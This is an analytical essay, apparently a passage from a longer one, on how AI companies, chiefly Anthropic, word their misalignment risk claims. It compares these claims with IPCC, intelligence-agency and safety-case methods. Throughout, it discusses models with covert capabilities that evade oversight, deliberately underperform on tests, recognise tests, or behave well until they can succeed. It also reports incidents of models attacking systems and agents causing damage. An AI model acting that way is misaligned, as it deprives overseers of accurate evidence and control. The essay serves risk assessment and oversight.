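| "Very unlikely" | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | 0–10% |
| "Unlikely" | Strong covert capabilities | 0–33% |
| "Somewhat unlikely" | That training produced unknown pervasive misalignment | Not on the scale |
| "Likely to be mitigated" | Catastrophic harm from known misalignment | 66–100% |
| "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Not on the scale |
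| "Low" | Expected harm from known misalignment | Not a likelihood |

None of these headings contains a number. Anthropic does have a section of definitions, but the terms Mowshowitz lists from it, such as "severe" and "pervasive", describe kinds of misalignment. The last column of the table therefore shows only what Anthropic would be claiming if it had adopted the IPCC's definitions.

Some of those claims would be alarming if read on the IPCC's scale. "Unlikely" would allow up to a one-in-three chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, which are abilities to evade the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic may well mean a much smaller chance. "Somewhat unlikely" is presumably weaker than "unlikely", so it could mean 40%, and a reader can't rule that out.

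Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest also stating the opposite of a claim, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. If harm is "likely to be mitigated" in the IPCC's sense, there is up to a one-in-three chance that it won't be.

The phrase is also ambiguous because "likely" normally describes the chance of an event, while Anthropic's argument, according to Mowshowitz, calls for the fraction of harm that would get past its safeguards. For example, a safeguard might have a 70% chance of stopping a disaster completely, or it might be certain to remove 70% of the harm. The expected harm is the same, but the first case leaves a 30% chance of the whole disaster, while the second always lets 30% of the harm through.

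"Low" is even harder to translate because the IPCC uses it for confidence or agreement, whereas Anthropic uses it for expected harm, which combines the probability of an event with how bad it would be. A 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million both come to ten expected deaths. Calling the expected harm "low" doesn't distinguish between these risks, though most people would want to know which one a company meant.

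OpenAI defines its main ratings, "High" and "Critical", but they are levels of capability and don't indicate how probable a catastrophe is.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has used "very low" for risks that it thought differed in size. In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and described itself as "moderately confident", which gave both a risk level and a confidence level, but in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, it rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

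In its April wording, Anthropic was honest that the risk had risen, but it didn't define a range for "very low", so nobody outside the company could tell how much the risk had risen or how much further it could rise before "very low" stopped being true. Such wording would suit people who revise their earlier estimates too little, though that doesn't show that Anthropic's staff did this.

In August the rating changed to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But it also thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, as The Next Web reports. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says its claims imply a very low risk, but it assesses the risk as "only low due to increased uncertainty".

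By Anthropic's account, this was mainly a fall in confidence, which the company recorded by raising the risk level. An IPCC team could have kept the likelihood the same and lowered its stated confidence. It could also have kept its confidence the same and moved from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", because "unlikely" covers a wider range that includes "very unlikely". Anthropic's single rating can't show which of these happened, and someone who saw only the headline would assume that the company had found its models more dangerous.

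Still, Anthropic had some reason to connect the two ideas, because doubt about an argument for safety can raise the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it's wrong. If the chance that the argument is wrong rises from 2% to 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from about 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 900. More than nine-tenths of the second figure comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The smaller the risk a company claims, the more it matters whether its argument is right.

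The incidents also bear on both scales, likelihood and confidence. A model attacking a real system during a test is evidence about how models behave, which bears on likelihood. Anthropic didn't notice until it went back through old test runs. This is evidence about its monitoring, and it affects confidence in claims about anything the monitoring was supposed to catch.

Anthropic kept another rating, for the risk from automated AI research, at "low" even though its confidence in that rating had fallen, according to Benzinga. It also kept the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons at "low", with substantial uncertainty, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Increased uncertainty therefore raised one rating and left another unchanged. "Low" may be a broad enough category to allow for more doubt than "very low" does, but no one can check this unless Anthropic defines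 both terms.

The change for known kinds of weapons is easier to classify. Anthropic had counted on filters that were off for its contractors, so the likelihood of harm had been higher than it thought. The discovery also lowered its confidence.

Mowshowitz agrees that the misalignment rating should be "low" and points out that Anthropic could hardly have chosen anything lower. Anthropic itself claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

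### Two claims in IPCC form

Anthropic's claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" might look like this:

> On 15 July 2026, it was very unlikely (0–10%) that Mythos 5 or Model 2 had severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had not detected (medium confidence).

Only "very unlikely" comes from Anthropic's heading. The range is the IPCC's, and the confidence level is a placeholder, included because "very unlikely" on its own would imply high or very high confidence. Anthropic would have to supply its own range and confidence level, and say whether the probability applies to each model or to the two together. If each had a 7% chance of being misaligned and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be about 13.5%, too high for "very unlikely".

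It would help to know how much Anthropic's staff disagreed. If ten people wrote down their estimates before discussing them and all fell between 1% and 3%, a reader could have more confidence than if the estimates ranged from 0.1% to 30%. Matching estimates could still reflect a shared mistake, since colleagues rely on much of the same evidence.

Outside opinion is mixed. Mowshowitz accepts the claim but has doubts about the arguments for it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questions how reliable Anthropic's alignment assessments are. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the misalignment section for METR, agreed as a best guess that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

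A fair summary might be medium agreement on limited evidence. The evidence is limited because nearly all of it comes from one company testing its own models, which may recognise the tests. The METR reviewers' opinions add little evidence, and agreement among them isn't independent confirmation, because they all worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review, though it made no redactions.

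The IPCC's rules might not even allow a likelihood here. Nobody can yet measure severe hidden misalignment directly, and researchers don't understand well how training produces it. For such cases, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report only evidence and agreement. A strict version would be much less reassuring:

> Anthropic found no severe, pervasive misalignment in Mythos 5 or Model 2 (limited evidence that there was none; medium agreement).

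That seems a little too strict for a company that has to decide whether to use its models. Anthropic will act on some estimate of the probability whether or not it publishes one, so publishing the estimate, marked as low confidence, is more useful than leaving it out. Mastrandrea and colleagues do allow low-confidence findings on matters of major concern if authors explain why they are presenting them.

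The overall rating needs more work. "The risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low" might become:

> In the six months after 15 July 2026, it is exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) that misaligned actions by these models will cause a catastrophe (medium confidence).

The period, probability and confidence level here are guesses, and Anthropic would have to define the size of the catastrophe in deaths or money. Anthropic also counts actions now that could cause harm later, such as a model making its successors misaligned, so the claim should include one period for when the model would act and another for how long afterwards the harm could follow.

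The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% every six months, the chance of at least one in five years would be almost 10%. A company that adopted the IPCC's words would need to add several categories below 1%, or state the probability as a number.

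## Can intelligence confidence levels and source ratings be used on company claims?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

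Intelligence agencies have since written rules for stating likelihood, confidence and source quality. The rules on sources are the most useful for company claims, because readers of a risk report depend mostly on what a single company with a stake in the outcome chooses to tell them.

### Kent's odds

Kent distinguished facts from two kinds of judgement. A briefing officer with a good aerial photograph knows where an airfield is. The officer may judge that it is "almost certainly" military, though somebody else knows for sure. Possibly nobody knows whether the other country will lengthen the runway, because its leaders may not have decided. A company's claim that its current models have no hidden misalignment is like the judgement that the airfield is military, while a claim about next year's models is more like a judgement about the runway.

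For judgements, Kent proposed five steps, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). An earlier version had eleven, but the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Kent treated "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", or about 75%. If OpenAI had been using Kent's vocabulary, its statement "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" would have meant there was about a one in four chance that Astra didn't meet it.

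Kent's office also labelled papers on questions it couldn't answer "intelligence assumptions for planning", and once printed a red warning across the tables in case somebody separated them from the caveats. OpenAI could use a similar label when it treats a model as over a threshold only because it can't rule this out, so that readers don't mistake a planning assumption for an estimate.

Some of Kent's colleagues thought the scheme gave words a bogus precision, and that many readers would ignore the definitions anyway. Later experiments with the IPCC's terms showed they had a point. But a survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, found much disagreement about what most expressions other than "probable" meant, so leaving the words undefined wasn't working either.

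### The American and British scales

US intelligence agencies didn't adopt common standards until 2007. The current rules are in *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. British agencies have a similar scale, the probability yardstick.

| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
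| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale has gaps between its terms, so none of them covers a 7% estimate. The American scale has no gaps, but its "very unlikely" starts at 5%. If Anthropic had used that scale in August, it would have been telling readers that there was at least a 1 in 20 chance of severe, pervasive misalignment that it hadn't noticed. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" can mean a chance close to zero, so readers learn very little from the phrase unless the company says which scale it is using.

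US agencies also rate their confidence, and they have explained the levels in notes attached to major estimates. High confidence means the information is good or the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or the sources have serious problems. When applying these levels, all the agencies look mainly at the quality of the sources, but only some consider how many assumptions the analysts made or whether someone may be trying to deceive them.

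Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. IPCC authors often do. The American rule exists because people confuse the two, a mistake that Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, also warns against. Anthropic's claim about hidden misalignment might look like this under the directive:

> It is very unlikely (5–20%) that Mythos 5 or Model 2 had severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had not detected. Confidence in this judgement is low because nearly all the evidence comes from one company's tests, which the models may have recognised as tests.

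The range and the confidence level are again placeholders. Putting the confidence level in a separate sentence leaves room to explain it, and the explanation is usually more useful to a reader than the word "low".

### What should confidence tell a decision-maker?

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that people use "confidence" to mean several things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people's estimates differ, and how much an estimate might change with new information. In an experiment, national security professionals responded differently to each when judging high-stakes decisions.

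The chance that an estimate will change matters most when a company is deciding whether to delay a release. In the earlier example, a release worth $1 billion risks a $100 billion catastrophe. If the company puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, it gains nothing on average by going ahead. Suppose a month of tests would show that the true chance is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. The company could then release the model in the first case, for an average gain of $900 million, and hold it back in the second. The tests are therefore worth $450 million on average, before subtracting any cost of delay. If no available test could change the estimate, waiting a month for more tests would achieve nothing, however poor the evidence.

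A board can't tell from "moderate confidence" alone which situation it is in. A company could fix this by also stating what evidence would change its estimate and when it expects to have that evidence.

### How stated confidence has turned out

Analysts' probabilities can be quite accurate. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes reported on 1,514 forecasts to which Canadian intelligence analysts had assigned numerical probabilities. They found that the analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities were closer to 50% than their record justified.

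AI companies may not share the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. The analysts had no stake in the events they forecast and could later find out whether they had been right. Companies do have a stake in their claims, and few of the important ones are ever clearly proved right or wrong. A handful of resolved forecasts is also too few to judge a company by. Someone who claims to be right 90% of the time, but is really right 70% of the time, still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right.

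The best-known failure of stated confidence is the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, in which the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Much of the case on biological weapons came from a defector codenamed Curveball, whose claims reached the Americans through German intelligence and turned out to be false. American officials had circulated nearly 100 reports from him, which made one man's story look like a large body of evidence.

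The agencies also had high confidence that they weren't detecting parts of the weapons programmes. They expected Iraq to hide things, so they didn't treat failing to find something as evidence that it didn't exist. People who worry about deceptive AI models can make the same mistake if they treat every clean test as a sign that the model noticed the test. The opposite mistake is to take a clean test at face value. A pass is only weak evidence of honesty when deceptive models pass almost as often as honest ones. If honest models pass a test 99% of the time and deceptive ones 95%, a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive should lower that to 9.6% after a pass.

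US intelligence assessments of the origin of COVID-19 are a public example of low-confidence judgments. In 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence. Other agencies declined to choose between the two. The Energy Department moved to the laboratory explanation in 2023 and the CIA in 2025, both with low confidence.

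Publishing the split was more honest than forcing an average because it showed readers that competent people disagreed. Companies could print dissenting views from staff in their risk reports, but they rarely do. METR is more open about disagreement. Brinsa notes that METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace was the view of most, but not all, of its team.

But the word "low" was easy to overlook or leave out. In their 2021 summary, the agencies assessed "with low confidence" that natural exposure was "most likely", combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence despite their own rule against doing so. When the Energy Department changed its view, the *Wall Street Journal* called a lab leak the "most likely" origin in a headline that left out the confidence level.

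### Rating the source apart from the information

NATO countries use a two-part rating, often called the Admiralty system. A letter shows how reliable the source is, and a number shows how credible the particular piece of information is.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
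| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

A usually reliable source can pass on a doubtful story (B4), and an unreliable one can report something that other sources confirm (E1). In practice, raters struggle to judge the source and the information separately. In a 1968 study of a US Army exercise, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that most reports got matching ratings, such as B2 or C3. If the letter nearly always predicts the number, the number adds very little information.

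People who read the ratings have trouble too. Mandel and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of ratings to two small groups of professional analysts, 25 and 27 people, and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the letter and the number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other or with their own earlier answers. People therefore interpret the system least consistently for conflicting ratings such as B4, where it should be most useful.

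### Why company claims resemble intelligence

Readers of company claims face several of the same problems as intelligence analysts: much of the evidence is secret, the main source wants a particular answer, and the subject may be deceptive.

Trials are also hard to repeat. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow software developers down. When METR tried the experiment again with newer tools, people dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they were afraid of having to do their normal work without AI.

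Cotra compares science to a court, which throws out rumours and impressions even when they are informative. Intelligence analysts keep such evidence and label it. That suits a company that has to make decisions before the science is settled, but it works only if analysts label the evidence honestly. An intelligence agency usually rates somebody else's information. When Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models, it is both the source and the analyst, and it also decides whether to release them, so somebody outside the company has to do the rating.

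### Rating the sources behind Anthropic's risk report

The table rates three sources on the risks in Anthropic's redacted August report.

| Source | What it drew on | What Anthropic could do before publication | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August report | Its own records | Write and redact the text | C |
| METR, October review | Anthropic's internal report | Redact any part, or block the review | B |
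| METR, November assessment | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | B |

Anthropic might deserve a B for plain facts, because it has volunteered damaging ones, including that the filters were off for eleven months. It gets a C here for judgements about its own risks, because it has an interest in the answer and its February rating relied on those filters.

METR gets a B because it is expert and has publicly criticised Anthropic's arguments. According to Bot Mutiny, it took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, would probably rate it lower. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues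 that an accountant with comparable ties couldn't audit a company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Friendships are harder to rule out than shareholdings, which Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't have (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR's criticisms are evidence against the worst version of this worry, but evaluators without such ties might still have been harsher.

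METR gets the same reliability letter both times, although it had far better access the second time. The letter rates a source's general reliability and doesn't account for what the source was able to see.

The numbers have a different problem. A claim can get a 3, "possibly true", either because nobody outside the company has checked the data or because somebody has and found it too close to call. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, with the August claim that the risk from misalignment is low. However, they had only Anthropic's own report, so they could check its reasoning but not its data. Counting this as confirmation would repeat the mistake with Curveball. A 3 seems fair, which makes the claim C3 from Anthropic and B3 from METR. The claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress is also a 3, because METR examined internal data and found it plausible that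 the models had crossed the threshold. Kent complained that "possibly true" did not belong in the middle of a scale of odds, and this is a good example of why.

Anthropic didn't use its veto, and Jurkovic's team made only minor wording changes, clarifications and some changes to their methodology before publication, without changing any conclusions. An unused veto makes a review only slightly weaker as evidence if readers know about it. A veto matters more when a company can commission several reviews in private and publish only the ones it likes. Suppose a reviewer would approve a safe model 80% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. A single favourable review is then 2.7 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the company commissions three independent reviews and publishes only favourable ones, readers will see at least one 99% of the time for a safe model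 and 66% of the time for an unsafe one, so the ratio falls to 1.5.

METR's terms with AI companies have been improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which none of the four participating companies had a right to approve publication, although METR says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Six METR staff have worked in Anthropic's offices since October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions but has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by the Japanese editor 春夏冬.

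The US directive has something better than a letter for recording all this. It asks analysts to describe what affects a source's quality, including its access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information and the chance of deception. For the August claim about misalignment, such a description might read:

> Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer. METR checked the reasoning but not the underlying data. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review but did not. The evidence concerns models as they were on 15 July 2026, and those models may have recognised some of the tests.

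This takes four sentences where the Admiralty system takes two characters, but a reader can dispute each of them.

### Should the evidence be public?

Even when a source is well described, readers still have to trust it. Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. For the November assessment, it gave the commercial reason. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers are relying on METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

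Cotra (2026) objects to that kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anybody to verify or disprove, so evaluators shouldn't start by checking them. They should start with their own questions, produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

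Cotra expects three benefits. Rival companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And people could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

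The argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards. If Anthropic published exactly how it monitors its models and how often the monitoring fails, competitors could copy the good parts, though attackers might learn something too. The argument is weaker for evidence about how AI speeds up research, because a rival could use the details to speed up its own work, and a faster race is one of the dangers Cotra wants to reduce. Cotra accepts that redactions will limit what evaluators can publish. When METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

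Fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to anyone. On 4 December Anthropic declined, for the same commercial reason, to give a British parliamentary committee the full November assessment. The committee's chair replied that day, in Byrne (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic could share it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. A leak would be a real risk. If Anthropic agrees, the committee could check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence METR saw, but outside scientists would still have to trust METR.

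## How strong is a conclusion that rests on a chain of claims?

A committee that saw everything METR saw would still have to decide whether METR's conclusion followed from it, and readers of a risk report have the same problem with its largest claims. "The risk from misalignment is low" rests on dozens of smaller claims, and no measurement could settle it. Readers can use GRADE, the IPCC's scales or the intelligence ratings to grade one of those smaller claims, but not to work out the probability of a conclusion that requires ten of them to be true.

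### Safety cases

Engineers set out arguments of this kind in safety cases, a format Britain formally introduced for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a common layout. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model can't carry out a serious cyberattack". Evidence establishes a fact, such as a log showing that the model failed all 50 test tasks. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, which here would be that the tasks were no harder than a real attack and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

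Companies often leave out the argument connecting their evidence to their claims, and many mistakes in that reasoning go unnoticed. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that goes directly from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Someone could accept every test result in such a case and still not know why those results rule out the risk.

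The people who write or review a safety case also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might fail. In the cyberattack example, one defeater is that the model noticed the test and held back. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, under which the safety team must either refute the defeater or accept it and change the argument or the AI system. Until the team does so, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion, count as unsupported, and any probabilities assigned to them are meaningless.

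This rule is harsh, because nobody can completely refute the worry that a model hides its abilities, so a strict reader would have to treat almost every AI safety case as unsupported. But it stops a company from listing a serious doubt under "limitations" and then ignoring it in the conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does something like this in its August report, conceding objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

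Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI safety cases have drifted from the practice they borrow from. In aerospace, a system is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices from the first design onward. Tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, are one step among many. Writers of AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. A safety case written that late can turn into "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

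The criticism is fair, but AI companies would struggle to copy the older practice. As Lee and colleagues point out, engineers build an aircraft to a specification and understand how its parts behave, whereas developers learn what an AI model can do only after training it. Care in training a model is weaker evidence of safety than care in designing a propeller, because the effects of training choices are much harder to predict.

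### What five 90% claims add up to

Suppose a conclusion needs five claims to be true, and each is 90% probable. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The argument as a whole is much weaker than any one of its claims, even though a reader might accept each of them.

Claims in a real argument are rarely independent, but there are still limits on the answer. Each claim has a 10% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is greatest when the failures never overlap, and it is then 5 × 10%, or 50%. So the chance that all five are true is at least 50%, however they depend on each other. It is at most 90%, which happens when the claims always stand or fall together. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the chances that each claim is false, the general rule is:

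1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ≤ chance that all n claims are true ≤ 1 − (largest q)

The lower limit on the probability that every claim is true drops quickly as an argument gets longer. For ten claims that are each 90% likely, the limit is zero, and the probability is 35% if the claims are independent. Five claims at 99% give a lower limit of 95%, so a company that wants to be 95% sure of a five-step argument should look for steps it is 99% sure of, though few claims about misalignment are that strong.

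Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability of the whole chain if each one already assumes that the earlier steps hold. The steps don't need to be independent. Part of Anthropic's August argument, that it would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm from internal use of its models, is a chain of this kind. It has four steps: a misaligned model would have to make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic was watching, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 66% chance of holding. Mowshowitz doubts the third step, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some minor misbehaviour, and the dangerous kind might not stand out from it.

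### When several reasons share one assumption

Some claims in a safety argument back each other up, because any one of several checks could catch a problem, so more checks should mean more confidence. Suppose four checks would each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of misaligned models will get past all four. A reader who initially put the chance that a model was misaligned at 10% should lower it to about 1 in 1,100 after four clean results, assuming that aligned models always pass.

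Suppose that one misaligned model in ten can hide from every check. The four checks together then miss about 11% of misaligned models, so the reader should lower the estimate only to about 1 in 85. A fifth check would hardly help, because the models that can hide from the first four would pass it too.

| Share of misaligned models that can hide from every check | Chance of misalignment after four clean results |
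|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1% | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 1 in 85 |
| 33% | 1 in 28 |

If there is a real chance that a model can hide from checks, that chance matters far more than the number of checks. A company that lists four reasons for a claim may in effect have only one, and the long list will make the claim look better supported than it is.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out eight numbered claims to show that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Five of them fill in a sum. Anthropic divides misalignment into a known kind and two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment would show up across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for the tests to have missed. For each kind:

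risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The three results add up to the total.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
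| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm (Claim 4) | Low, rated together with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 cover what the sum leaves out. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. The eight it lists range from deliberately poor work on safety research to undermining decisions in governments. Claim 8 is that there is little risk from anyone making a model misaligned on purpose.

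As Mowshowitz notes, the formula is true by definition, so it helps only if somebody can estimate the parts. Anthropic rates them in words such as "very low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. The layout is still better than a general assurance, because a critic can reject one entry in the table and see how that affects the conclusion.

Most of the table depends on Claim 1, which is not listed there. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight without leaving evidence. A long period with no sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there was none if Claim 1 is true, but a dangerous model with strong covert capabilities could have produced the same record. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

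The evidence for Claim 1 is that models do badly when testers ask them to reason without writing their reasoning down, to omit things from their written reasoning, or to disguise what they are doing. These are sensible tests, but a model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now and takes some reassurance from research on what happens inside the models. Cotra is more pessimistic about the whole field, and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests companies use.

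Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", shows how much can depend on a shared assumption. Anthropic supports it in four ways:

| Source of evidence | What Anthropic concludes from it |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | "Unlikely" |
| Experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave | "Somewhat unlikely" |
| The training process for the current models | "Somewhat unlikely" |
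| The alignment assessment of the current models | "Unlikely" |

The conclusion is stronger than any of its four supports, which is legitimate if they are reasonably independent, as with the four checks above. But the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from the alignment assessment both depend on the assumption that a misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment, which is Claim 1. The experiments depend less on this assumption, though Anthropic has become less confident in them since the Hugging Face incident. The training process is the kind of evidence that Feakins and colleagues want more of, but it is one of the two supports that Anthropic finds least convincing.

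The parts of the sum can also fail together. Take the row for unknown pervasive misalignment, with invented numbers. Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 1% chance of this kind of misalignment, and 10% of the harm would get past the safeguards. If it is false, those figures are 30% and 90%. Averaging each figure separately gives a 3.9% chance of misalignment and 18% of the harm getting through, which multiply to 0.7% of the possible harm.

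That answer is four times too small. The formula should use the share of harm that would get through if pervasive misalignment exists, and if it exists and nobody has noticed it, Claim 1 is more likely to be false. With these numbers, Claim 1 would then have a 77% chance of being false, 72% of the harm would get through, and the product would be 2.8%. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Claim 6 without the arithmetic, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists, it went undetected, so the company is unlikely to have mitigated it. Anthropic partly allows for this, since it calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" in this case and relies mostly on such misalignment being rare.

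Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7. Anthropic prepared for the eight pathways it had thought of, so its defences against those are poor evidence about how it would handle any it missed. The Hugging Face incident is a good example of such a gap. Most of the damage at OpenAI was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals, while Anthropic's analysis concentrates on harm that a model intends.

Anthropic also published Claude's review of the assessment. The review raised the concern that the models might have learned to do well on the alignment assessment in particular. Such criticism is worth reading whoever wrote it, but praise from Claude would be much weaker evidence, because a reader who doubted Claim 1 would have to doubt the praise too.

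### A right answer with a weak argument

In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low rating mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

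An argument can fail while its conclusion is true, so there is no contradiction here. Suppose Anthropic's argument has a 59% chance of being sound, like the five claims earlier, and that if it is unsound, there is still a 95% chance that the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage. The overall chance that the risk is low is then 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.95, or about 98%. If the same argument were made about a more capable model, for which the risk would have only a 50% chance of being low if the argument were unsound, the overall chance would drop to about 80%.

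METR's agreement in October therefore supports the August rating well, but it is poor support for giving a later model the same rating. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Mowshowitz suggests a reason to expect a sudden change. A model that understands the consequences of being caught may behave well until it has a good chance of succeeding, which could be long after it first becomes able to do harm. If so, the good record of earlier models, which is one of the four supports for Claim 3, is weak evidence about later ones.

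Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments from the report and finished it slightly less confident that the risk was low. This reaction is reasonable because Anthropic knows more about its models than anyone else and has good reason to present its best case. If its argument is weak, a strong one may not exist yet.

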